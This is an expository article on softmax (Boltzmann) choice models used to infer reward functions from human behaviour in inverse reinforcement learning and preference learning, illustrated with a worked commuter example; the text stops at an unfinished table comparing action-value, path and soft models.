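# Noisy-optimal choice models for inferring rewards from behaviour

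## Why behaviour is treated as noisy evidence of what someone wants

A noisy-optimal choice model assumes that people pick options that are better by their own standards more often than worse ones, but not every time. Machine learning researchers use such models to infer a person's wants, which they cannot observe, from recorded choices, such as a driver's routes through a city or a rater's judgements of which of two answers is better. They represent these wants as a reward function, which gives numerical scores to outcomes, states or actions. A system can then use the reward function to predict what the person will do next or to plan on the person's behalf.

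Inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns good behaviour from it.) *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its statement of the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked in 1998 which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Preference learning infers the reward function from judgements instead, in which someone compares two items or rates one. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) treats both kinds of data together.

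The approach appeals because people often cannot write down what they want. Even a cooperative driver may struggle to describe the trade-offs behind good driving, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving and worldwide navigation in Google Maps among the approach's uses. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on the use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that a wrong reward function does no harm if the aim is only to imitate someone and the imitation comes out well, but that it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

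### States, actions and action values

The chooser's situation is usually described as a Markov decision process. A commuter's drive to work can serve as an example. A state is the situation at one moment, such as being at the junction outside the house at eight o'clock. An action is something the commuter can do in that state, such as turning towards the motorway. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, a commuter who takes the main road might find the level crossing open four mornings in five. The reward function scores what happens, such as −0.8 for a stretch of stop-start traffic. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81%. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state,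 such as "take the motorway unless the radio reports a crash".

The action value, written Q*, combines all of these. It is the expected discounted total reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

Here s is the present state, a is the action, s′ is a possible next state, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The sum runs over all next states, and V*(s′) is the highest action value available in s′. Suppose slow traffic on the main road gives the commuter an immediate reward of −0.8. The best continuation is worth 3 if the crossing is open and −2 if it is closed, in which case the commuter can wait or turn round. The main road's action value is then −0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2)) = 1. If similar calculations give the motorway 2 and the river road 0, a commuter who never erred would take the motorway every day.

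### Exact optimality

That flawless commuter is the first formal model of the link between wants and actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterised every reward function for which that holds. In the form in which Amin and Singh restate the theorem, a policy π is optimal exactly when

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action a,

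where Q is the value of taking an action and following π from then on. In words, no alternative beats the action the person takes. For a fixed policy the values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality, and finding the reward functions that satisfy them all is a routine computation.

If we assume that people always choose optimally, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes the motorway shows only that it is worth at least as much to them as the main road or the river road. Values of (2, 1, 0) for the motorway, main road and river road fit this behaviour. So do (20, 10, 0) and (102, 101, 100), which Amin and Singh regard as harmless variants, like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. But (2, 0, 1) also fits, and it implies that the commuter would prefer the river road when the motorway is closed, whereas (2,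 1, 0) implies that they would prefer the main road. Even (0, 0, 0) fits, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir give a small example of the more serious ambiguity, in which different rewards explain the same behaviour. From one state, the expert's action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. An expert who keeps returning to that state may value it, or may value either of the other two. Amin and Singh prove that watching the same person in other environments can distinguish between such explanations, but an all-zero reward remains possible however many environments are used.

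Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the reward functions that fit, picking one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* similarly maximises the reward gap between the expert and a policy that acts at random. These heuristics yield a usable reward function, but the data do not support it any better than the other reward functions that fit.

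### One mistake is enough

The more damaging problem with assuming exact optimality is that it allows no mistakes, and people make them. Suppose the commuter's true values are (2, 1, 0), and they take the motorway from Monday to Thursday, then absent-mindedly take the river road on Friday. Under the assumption of optimality, Friday's trip implies that the river road is worth at least as much as the motorway, which permanently rules out the true reward function. The earlier trips imply the reverse, so only reward functions that score the two roads equally remain, including the all-zero reward.

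In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS data. They observed that quite often no single reward function makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The driver may have erred, or the model of the road network may omit something the driver cared about.

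Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a case that the assumption of perfect rationality cannot explain. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and the payoff shrinks slightly with each day of delay. If she were perfectly rational, she would do the task on the first day or never. Instead she does it on the last day, as people do, and no payoff for finishing makes that sequence of choices optimal.

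Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, fitted GPS devices to cars in Minneapolis–St. Paul and compared the routes people drove with the fastest ones available. Only 13.5% of commuting trips followed the fastest route exactly, or 21.7% if routes differing by up to a tenth count as the same. But across all trips, about half took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. A noisy-optimal model predicts roughly this pattern, with small losses common and large ones rare.

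The traffic figures do not prove that drivers make mistakes, though. Some of these drivers may have been dropping off a child or stopping for coffee, or may have liked the other road better, as Zhu and Levinson acknowledge. A GPS trace does not show whether a driver took a slower route by mistake or because they wanted something that the researchers left out of the reward function.

Repeated choices are cleaner evidence of noise, because what the person wants has had little time to change. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects faced one of their earlier choices a second time and gave the same answer in 70.8% of cases. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such studies. The experimenters had picked choices where the subject was close to indifferent, so the 70.8% figure does not describe choices in general. Even so, under a model with a fixed strict preference and no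 noise, a subject would never reverse a choice.

### From a choice to a belief

A choice model gives the probability of each option under a given reward function, rather than only whether the reward function permits it. If every probability is above zero, a single action can count against a reward function but cannot eliminate it.

Ramachandran and Amir built their method on this idea. In their model an expert is more likely to take an action the higher its action value, and the tilt towards good actions is steeper the more confidence the observer has in the expert's skill. The formula they chose is the softmax rule, under which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. Bayes' rule then converts choices into beliefs about reward functions:

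P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

The prior is the belief in reward function R before seeing any choices. The likelihood comes from the choice model. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the beliefs over all reward functions add up to one.

Suppose the commuter is equally likely to be hurried, scenic or indifferent, and β = 1. A hurried commuter values the motorway, main road and river road at 2, 1 and 0, so the softmax rule gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A scenic commuter's values are in the reverse order, and so are the probabilities. An indifferent commuter takes each road with probability one third. On Monday the observer sees the commuter take the motorway.

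| Candidate | Values (motorway, main road, river road) | Prior | Likelihood of the motorway | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2, 1, 0 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.222 | 0.611 |
| Scenic | 0, 1, 2 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.306 |

The products add up to 0.363, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The likelihood of a whole week is the product of the likelihoods of the separate days. After four days on the motorway and the slip on Friday, the hurried account has a probability of 81%, the indifferent one 19% and the scenic one 0.2%. Without the slip, the hurried account would be at 97%. If the observer assumed exactly optimal choices, the same week would perversely make them certain that the commuter is indifferent, because Friday's choice would rule out the hurried account and Monday's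 would rule out the scenic one.

In this example, the all-zero reward is still consistent with any behaviour, but it makes the three roads equally likely, so each motorway day counts as evidence against it.

The larger β is, the more a slip counts against the hypothesis that the commuter is hurried. With β = 3 instead of 1, a hurried commuter is so unlikely to make Friday's slip that, after the same five days, the commuter is more likely to be indifferent than hurried, by 68% to 32%.

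Multiplying the probabilities of each day's choice assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the expert's policy stays the same over time and that the expert is trying to collect reward, not exploring. A commuter who takes the river road on Friday to find out how long it takes would break both assumptions, and the calculation above would wrongly count that choice as a mistake.

The prior also matters, especially with few observations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for an observer who knows nothing, and one concentrated near zero when most states probably carry no reward. They also show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a particular prior of the second kind, so its tie-breaking rule is an unstated prior.

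In simulations with up to 1,000 states, a Bayesian method recovered reward functions substantially closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's method did. The simulated experts were a learner stopped before it reached its best policy and a planner with a limited horizon. Neither chose by the softmax rule that the Bayesian method assumes, so the gain did not depend on that choice model being exactly right.

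### What β means, and what papers call it

In the softmax rule as written here, β multiplies the values. When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Bajgar and colleagues call β the rationality coefficient. The temperature is 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choice.

Papers use the term "temperature" inconsistently. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the multiplier and call 1/α the temperature, which follows the convention in physics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also follows it, calling β an inverse temperature. But Skalse and Abate call the same multiplier β a temperature parameter. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) divides the values by a parameter λ and calls it an inverse temperature, although in physics it would be the temperature.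 Readers therefore have to check the formula to know what a larger number means. If the parameter multiplies the values, a larger number means a more reliable chooser, and if it divides them, a noisier one.

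## The softmax choice rule and the arguments for it

Written out in full, the softmax rule gives the probability of choosing option a as

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where V(a) is the option's value and the sum, the normaliser, runs over every option b in the choice set, including a itself. Economists know the rule as the multinomial logit model. Many AI papers refer to it as Boltzmann rationality, because a formula in statistical physics has the same form.

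The commuter's motorway, main road and river road are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, their weights are e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 11.107, gives choice probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, the weights are 403.4, 20.1 and 1, and the probability of choosing the motorway rises to about 0.95.

| β | Motorway | Main road | River road | Average value lost |
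|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

The last column gives the commuter's average shortfall compared with taking the motorway every day.

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the normaliser and leaves a simple relation between their log-odds and their values:

log(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (V(a) − V(b))

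Each extra unit of value therefore multiplies the odds of choosing one road over another by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 3, regardless of which other roads are open. Adding a constant to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Multiplying every value by a constant does change the probabilities if β stays fixed. For example, at β = 1, a commuter with values of (20, 10, 0) would take the motorway on all but about one day in 22,000.

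The rule also separates (2, 1, 0) from (2, 0, 1), because the two predict different second-favourite roads, whereas exact optimality could not separate them. As β grows without limit, a choice shows only that no other option was better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that this limit turns each choice back into a set of inequalities on the reward function, like those of Ng and Russell.

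### Pairs and rankings

With two options, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(a) − V(b))))

If the motorway is closed and β = 1, the commuter takes the main road rather than the river road with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Developers of language models now use it to learn from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. A reward function scores each answer, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that the rater prefers one to the other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

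The model needs few parameters. Ten items form 45 pairs, but nine numbers fix all 45 probabilities, because only differences in value count. However, the model requires preferences to be transitive. If the motorway beats the main road 73% of the time and the main road beats the river road 73% of the time, the motorway must beat the river road at least 73% of the time (88% under Bradley–Terry). Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, where each option usually beats one rival and loses to the other.

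The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the full set, then from what is left, and so on. At β = 1, the commuter ranks the motorway first, the main road second and the river road third with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and ranks them in the reverse order with probability 0.090 × 0.269 = 0.024. The three rankings that place the motorway above the main road have a total probability of 0.731, the same as under Bradley–Terry, and the two models agree on every other pair too.

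Ranking options from the top down is a separate assumption. In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen call it the "Ranking Postulate", which the model needs in addition to an axiom about single choices. If the commuter instead eliminated the worst road first, using the same exponential rule but with lower-valued roads more likely to be eliminated, the probability of the order motorway, river road, main road would be 0.216 instead of 0.179.

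### Luce's choice axiom

Researchers can fit these formulas to data without a theory of choice. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976) remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that they could use "(misuse)" the multinomial logit in this way. But an observer who treats the fitted V as a measure of what someone wants needs a reason to think, or at least to assume, that people choose as the formulas describe.

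The oldest general argument comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom about what happens when options disappear. If S is a smaller choice set taken from a larger set T, then

P(a from S) = P(a from T) / Σ P(b from T), with the sum over the options b in S.

Under the softmax rule, closing one road leaves the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others unchanged. A commuter who takes the main road with probability 0.245 and the river road with probability 0.090 when all three roads are open should take them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 when the motorway is closed.

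The softmax rule follows from the axiom in two steps. First, let each road's weight be its probability in the full set. The axiom then gives the road's probability in any smaller set as its weight divided by the sum of the weights in that set. Second, if no weight is zero, each one can be written as exp(β × V), which just defines V as the weight's logarithm divided by β.

This second step establishes only that the softmax rule holds on some scale, which need not be the person's reward function. A commuter who chose between roads worth 2 and 1 with odds of 2 to 1, rather than the softmax odds of e² to e, would also satisfy the axiom. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* accordingly treats Luce's rule and the multinomial logit as equivalent only "with an appropriate transformation". Anyone who uses the softmax rule to infer rewards therefore has to assume that the scale is the reward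 function.

Luce defended the axiom by imagining someone who narrows the options to a shortlist and then picks from it. Hamilton and colleagues explain that Luce argued the chance of choosing a given option should not depend on which shortlist came first in a simple decision, though he accepted that it might in a complex one. The axiom is therefore a claim about how people choose, and experimenters can test it by removing options. A well-known problem is that it handles near-duplicate options badly, which is part of the question of what the choice set contains.

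For choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model follows from a simpler premise, that odds multiply along a chain. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with showing this in 1955. Under this premise, if the motorway is favoured over the main road by 2.7 to 1, and the main road over the river road by 2.7 to 1, the motorway must be favoured over the river road by 7.4 to 1.

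### Noise in the values

In a different argument, the randomness is in the values. Each morning the commuter values every road at V plus some noise and takes the road with the highest total. Suppose the noise is independent across roads and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). A larger β means less noise.

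Each road a has weight w(a) = exp(β × V(a)), and W is the sum of these weights. The chance that road a's noisy value falls below x is then exp(−w(a) × exp(−βx)). Because the draws are independent, the chance that all the roads' noisy values fall below x is the product of these chances, exp(−W × exp(−βx)). To find the chance that road a has the highest noisy value, we add up, over every possible x, the chance that its value is x and the others are lower. The result is w(a) / W, which is the softmax rule.

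Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found this result but did not publish it. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed the model into a tool for econometrics. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), John Yellott showed that only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities with three options, although some other distributions also give them with pairs. He also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker premise than Luce's, which is that replacing each option with the same number of copies leaves the probability of choosing each kind of option unchanged. For example, a canteen that puts out ten plates of each dish instead of one should not change what diners eat. Gumbel noise satisfies this premise if each plate gets its own independent noise, because the highest of ten draws has the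 same distribution as a single draw shifted up by a constant, and adding the same constant to every dish does not affect the choice.

People's noise may not follow a Gumbel distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which an impression of an option arises from many small stimuli. The noise is close to normal if the impression is the average of the stimuli, but for many kinds of stimulus it is Gumbel if the impression is the strongest of them. The second case would fit a commuter who judged a road by its most vivid feature, but it is hard to see why people would judge options this way in general. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that the Gumbel assumption has no clear economic or psychological justification. The derivation describes how people choose only if we accept this assumption, which was chosen largely because it produces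 the softmax formula.

The noise also has two possible meanings. A psychologist may read it as error in the commuter's judgement. Econometricians often read it as everything the commuter knows and the researcher does not, such as a parcel to collect near the river. On this reading the commuter makes no mistakes, and the "noise" is part of what the commuter wants. Researchers cannot tell from choice probabilities alone which reading is right. Zhu and Levinson had the same difficulty with their drivers' detours.

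### Assuming as little as possible

Jeon, Milli and Dragan argue instead from what the observer doesn't know. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough rather than search for the best. They model this by assuming that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall, so Jeon and colleagues select one using the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the pattern that is most spread out and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

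The entropy of a set of choice probabilities is −Σ P(a) × log P(a). To maximise it while holding the average value fixed, attach a multiplier β to the average and another multiplier, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

−log P(a) − 1 + β × V(a) + μ = 0,

so P(a) is proportional to exp(β × V(a)). The size of the shortfall fixes β. For the commuter, an average loss of 0.425 corresponds to β = 1 and a loss of 0.052 to β = 3. A loss of more than 1, which is worse than choosing at random, would make β negative.

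A commuter who took the motorway on 57.5% of days, the main road on 42.5% and the river road never would also lose 0.425 on average. The entropy of that pattern is 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the softmax rule. An observer who assumed this pattern would be claiming that the commuter never takes the river road, which the average loss does not support.

This is advice to an observer rather than a finding about people. It also departs from satisficing as Simon meant it. Someone who accepts the first road worth at least 1 never takes the river road, whereas a softmax chooser with the same average loss sometimes does. The two ideas coincide only if "good enough" refers to the average over many choices. Hamilton and colleagues mention that Luce doubted maximum entropy was the right tool for studying choice at all. They also describe a version of the argument for paired comparisons that doesn't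 assume satisficing. Among all models in which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, Bradley–Terry has the highest entropy.

### A price on thinking

The entropy term also appears if thinking takes effort, which is again an assumption about the chooser. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, represent a person's habits as the probabilities P₀ of taking each option before thinking. Moving away from these habits takes effort. Ortega and Braun assume that the effort of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was, that less probable events take more effort, and that making an event certain in two stages takes the same total effort as doing it in one. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so the effort must be −(1/β) × log(probability). Making a one-in-four event certain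 therefore takes twice as much effort as making a one-in-two event certain.

The person then chooses probabilities P that maximise average value minus the cost of departing from habit:

Σ P(a) × V(a) − (1/β) × Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / P₀(a))

The solution is P(a) proportional to P₀(a) × exp(β × V(a)), which reduces to the plain softmax rule only if the person starts out equally inclined towards every option. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes this case as an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy to find out which are good.

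The condition about habit matters for inferring rewards. Suppose the commuter's habits favour the main road, with P₀ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the motorway, main road and river road. At β = 1 the choice probabilities become 0.447, 0.493 and 0.060. An observer who assumed the plain softmax rule would conclude that the commuter slightly prefers the main road to the motorway, although the motorway is worth one unit more.

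Ortega and Braun point out that their formula can describe someone with limited resources for processing information, or serve as an observer's best estimate given a known average value. The second interpretation is Jeon and colleagues' argument in another form. Because the mathematics is the same for both, success in predicting behaviour would not show that people actually have such limits.

Matějka and McKay give the economic version, which is more specific about what the effort buys. The chooser does not know today's payoffs but can investigate them. A commuter might check a traffic app, listen to the radio or ring a colleague who has already set off. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy, and this is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the commuter needs to ask. The commuter also decides which questions to ask. Matějka and McKay prove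 that the best strategy leads to

P(a) = P₀(a) × exp(V(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) × exp(V(b)/λ),

where λ is the price of information, so 1/λ plays the part of β, and P₀(a) is how often the commuter takes road a across all kinds of morning. The formula reduces to plain softmax when the options look interchangeable before any investigation. The three roads do not, since the commuter already knows that the motorway is usually fastest.

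In this derivation, the shape of the errors follows from what the person finds worth learning, so there is no need to assume a Gumbel distribution. The derivation also predicts that people will err less when the stakes are higher, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the cost of information. However, it replaces the assumption about noise with one about the cost of information, and Matějka and McKay say that their results "depend crucially" on that assumption. Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to explaining why a sensible person would choose by softmax, but it applies to someone who is still finding out what the options are worth. It explains less about the mistakes of someone who already knows the options well.

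### Cheap and costly mistakes under other rules

Two common alternatives to softmax treat mistakes differently. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise in each value is normally distributed. In a cruder rule, the person chooses the best option most of the time and picks at random otherwise. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes these random picks as either slips in carrying out an action or deliberate experiments.

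The table gives the chance of picking the worse of two roads under each rule. The noise is set so that all three rules agree when the roads differ by 1.

| Choice model | Roads differ by 0.1 | Roads differ by 1 | Roads differ by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.67% |
| Normal noise | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.10% |
| Occasional random pick | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

Softmax and normal noise are almost indistinguishable for small mistakes, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar results when fitted to real comparisons. They differ more for large mistakes. If the roads differed by 10, the chance of a mistake would be one in 22,000 under softmax and less than one in a billion under normal noise. An observer who assumed normal noise would therefore treat that single mistake as much stronger evidence against the true reward function. If mistakes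 instead come from occasional random picks, their probability doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the observer learns no more from a large mistake than from a small one.

*Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* combines the two rules by mixing a softmax rule with a small probability of choosing at random. With two options and a 2% chance of a random pick, every mistake has a probability of at least 1%, however much reward it loses, while mistakes that lose little reward remain about as common as under softmax alone. This mixture seems better than either rule alone at describing a person who usually weighs the options but occasionally presses the wrong button.

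### How well the rule fits people

Experiments give good evidence that people make mistakes less often when the mistakes would lose them more. In *The formation of preference in risky choice*, participants chose between lotteries. When one lottery offered both a larger prize and a better chance of winning it, they picked it 97% of the time. Across the main trials, their choices followed the difference in expected value, and they took longer to decide when the difference was small. Occasional random picks alone would not make choices follow value so smoothly. But normally distributed noise would produce much the same pattern, and the softmax rule does not predict decision times.

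The repeated gambles from the previous section can be put on the same scale. If every pair were equally close in value and each answer were independent of the last, someone who gave the same answer 70.8% of the time would be choosing their favourite about 82% of the time. Under the softmax rule, that corresponds to a value difference of 1.5 when β = 1.

More direct tests of the formula have had mixed results. Researchers have fitted 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory to experimental choices, and the best version used the logistic curve. Cumulative prospect theory models how people distort amounts and probabilities when they weigh gambles. The result therefore favours the curve when values have already been adjusted to match human judgement, but it is weaker support for applying softmax to plain expected rewards.

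*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) tested the two models on two undergraduates who sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, in one condition with payoffs that favoured some answers. Their judgements departed substantially from Luce's model, especially when payoffs were biased, but showed no significant departure from the Thurstone model. Since the Thurstone model also used logistic noise, the shape of the curve does not explain why Luce's model fitted worse. The study is slim evidence about what people want, because it tested only two listeners judging loudness.

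Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, identifies a problem that arises even when the curve fits well. If choice probabilities depend only on value differences, a person with a higher estimated aversion to risk is not necessarily more likely to choose the safe option. Suppose two people, both with β = 1, choose between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. The first values money at its square root, so the sure £40 is worth 6.32 and the gamble 5, and they choose the safe option 79% of the time. The second is more averse to risk and values money at its tenth root, so the sure £40 is worth 1.45 and the gamble 0.79. Because this difference is smaller, the second person chooses the safe option only 66% of the time.

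## What the rule is applied to: action values, whole paths or regret

So far the commute has been a single choice among three roads. A real drive consists of dozens of turns, and each affects which come next. To apply the softmax rule to such a sequence, a researcher has to decide what goes into the exponential. It could be the value of each turn, assuming perfect driving afterwards, or the total reward of the whole route. If someone is comparing two stretches of driving, it could also be how far each stretch departs from the best decisions. These choice models share a formula, but observers who use different ones can infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

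### One action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to each action separately, with the optimal action value in the exponent. The likelihood of a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions, is

P(demonstration | R) = Π [exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, b))].

The product Π runs over the recorded steps, and the sum runs over every action b available in state s. The formula omits the chances of traffic jams and closed level crossings because, as Bajgar and colleagues explain, they are the same under every candidate reward function and so cancel in Bayes' rule. Their 2026 method still uses this likelihood, which they describe as standard.

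Q* is calculated on the assumption of perfect behaviour from the next step onwards, so the model describes someone who may slip at any step but values each action as though they will not slip again. Suppose the commuter can stay on the main road, now worth 1.9, or take a short cut through a housing estate, worth 2 if they make the right turn inside the estate and 0 if they make the wrong one. With β = 1, they make the wrong turn 12% of the time, so the short cut is worth only 1.76 on average. A driver who knew their own error rate would favour the main road. Under the model, the short cut is slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.52, because its action value is 2.

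### Whole routes

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues apply the rule to entire routes:

P(route | R) = exp(β × total reward of the route) / Σ exp(β × total reward of each possible route)

Their own formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a route's features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. They derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy, requiring the average features to match those of the recorded drives, whereas Jeon and colleagues fixed the average value. Many probability distributions over routes would match those feature averages. The formula gives the most spread-out one, and the weights that achieve the match serve as the estimated rewards.

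The two models disagree even in a deterministic environment. For example, there might be three equally good routes from A to B, one with its own road out of A and two that share a road out of A and fork later. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-value model gives each road out of A a probability of one half, because both have the same action value, and then splits the shared road's half equally at the fork. The separate route therefore gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. On the way back from B to A, the action-value model's probabilities change because the forks come in different places.

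Researchers call this effect label bias. It can make a worse route more probable than the best one. Suppose the separate route is worth 1, and the shared road now leads to three routes worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1. With β = 1, the action-value model gives the separate route a probability of 0.45 and the best route only 0.20. The path model gives them 0.23 and 0.28, respectively.

Ziebart and colleagues count this against the action-value model, but whether it is a defect depends on how people choose. A driver who picks a route from a map before leaving resembles the path model, while one who decides at each junction may resemble the action-value model. The path model also makes a direction more probable just because more routes lead that way, which makes sense only if the driver sees those routes as real alternatives.

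The Pittsburgh taxi data modestly favour the path model. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the path model's most probable route covered 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-value model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The path model also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-value model did, on a geometric average. Part of that difference in probability may arise because the researchers limited the path model to a set of reasonably good routes.

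### When outcomes are random

The Pittsburgh road map contained no randomness, since a given turn always led to the same road. Often, however, a person chooses the actions and chance decides the rest of the path. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008:

P(path | R) ∝ (product of the chances of its outcomes) × exp(β × total reward)

They justified it by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The formula can fail badly when that assumption is false.

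Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 3 or −3 with equal chance. Their expected values are 1 and 0, so at β = 1 a softmax over expected values assigns the safe action probability 0.73. The path formula assigns it a different probability.

| Path | Chance of the outcome | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.213 |
| Gamble, wins | 0.5 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 0.785 |
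| Gamble, loses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The gamble now has a probability of 0.79. The table also implies that people who gamble win 99.8% of the time, although the odds are even, because the formula treats the chooser as though they could also choose whether the gamble wins. A larger loss would barely change the gamble's probability, which would still be 0.79 if losing paid −300 instead of −3.

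This error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose an observer knows the gamble's payoffs and wants to infer the value of the safe action from a person who takes it 73% of the time, as a softmax over expected values predicts. To explain that frequency with the path formula, the observer would have to conclude that the safe action is worth 3.3 rather than 1. The observer would then mistake a sensible weighing of the odds for an unusually strong preference for the safe action.

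In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues make the same objection to Jeon and colleagues' account, which treats demonstrations as choices among whole trajectories. When outcomes are random, a person cannot choose a trajectory in advance and instead chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

### Soft action values

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built a model in which later outcomes cannot influence earlier actions. Their method matches the average features of the recorded behaviour while maximising causal entropy, which is the entropy of each action given only what the person has seen so far.

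The solution resembles the equation for Q*, which is one of a family known as Bellman equations. With β and the discount factor included, the soft Bellman equations are

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)).

The first equation averages over chance outcomes in the usual way. The second replaces the highest action value with a smooth version of the maximum. To solve them, a program starts at the last step, where there is no future to consider, and works backwards. The likelihood of a demonstration is then

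P(demonstration | R) = Π [exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_soft(s, b))].

Because the sum in the denominator equals exp(β × V_soft(s)), each action has probability exp(β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))). If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the next state's V_soft. When we multiply the probabilities along a path, every V_soft except the one at the start cancels, leaving exp(β × (total reward − V_soft(start))), which is the path formula. The soft model therefore agrees with the path model when outcomes are certain, and it avoids the path formula's mistake about luck when they are random.

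| Predicted probability, β = 1 | Optimal action values | Whole paths | Soft action values |
|---|---|---|---|
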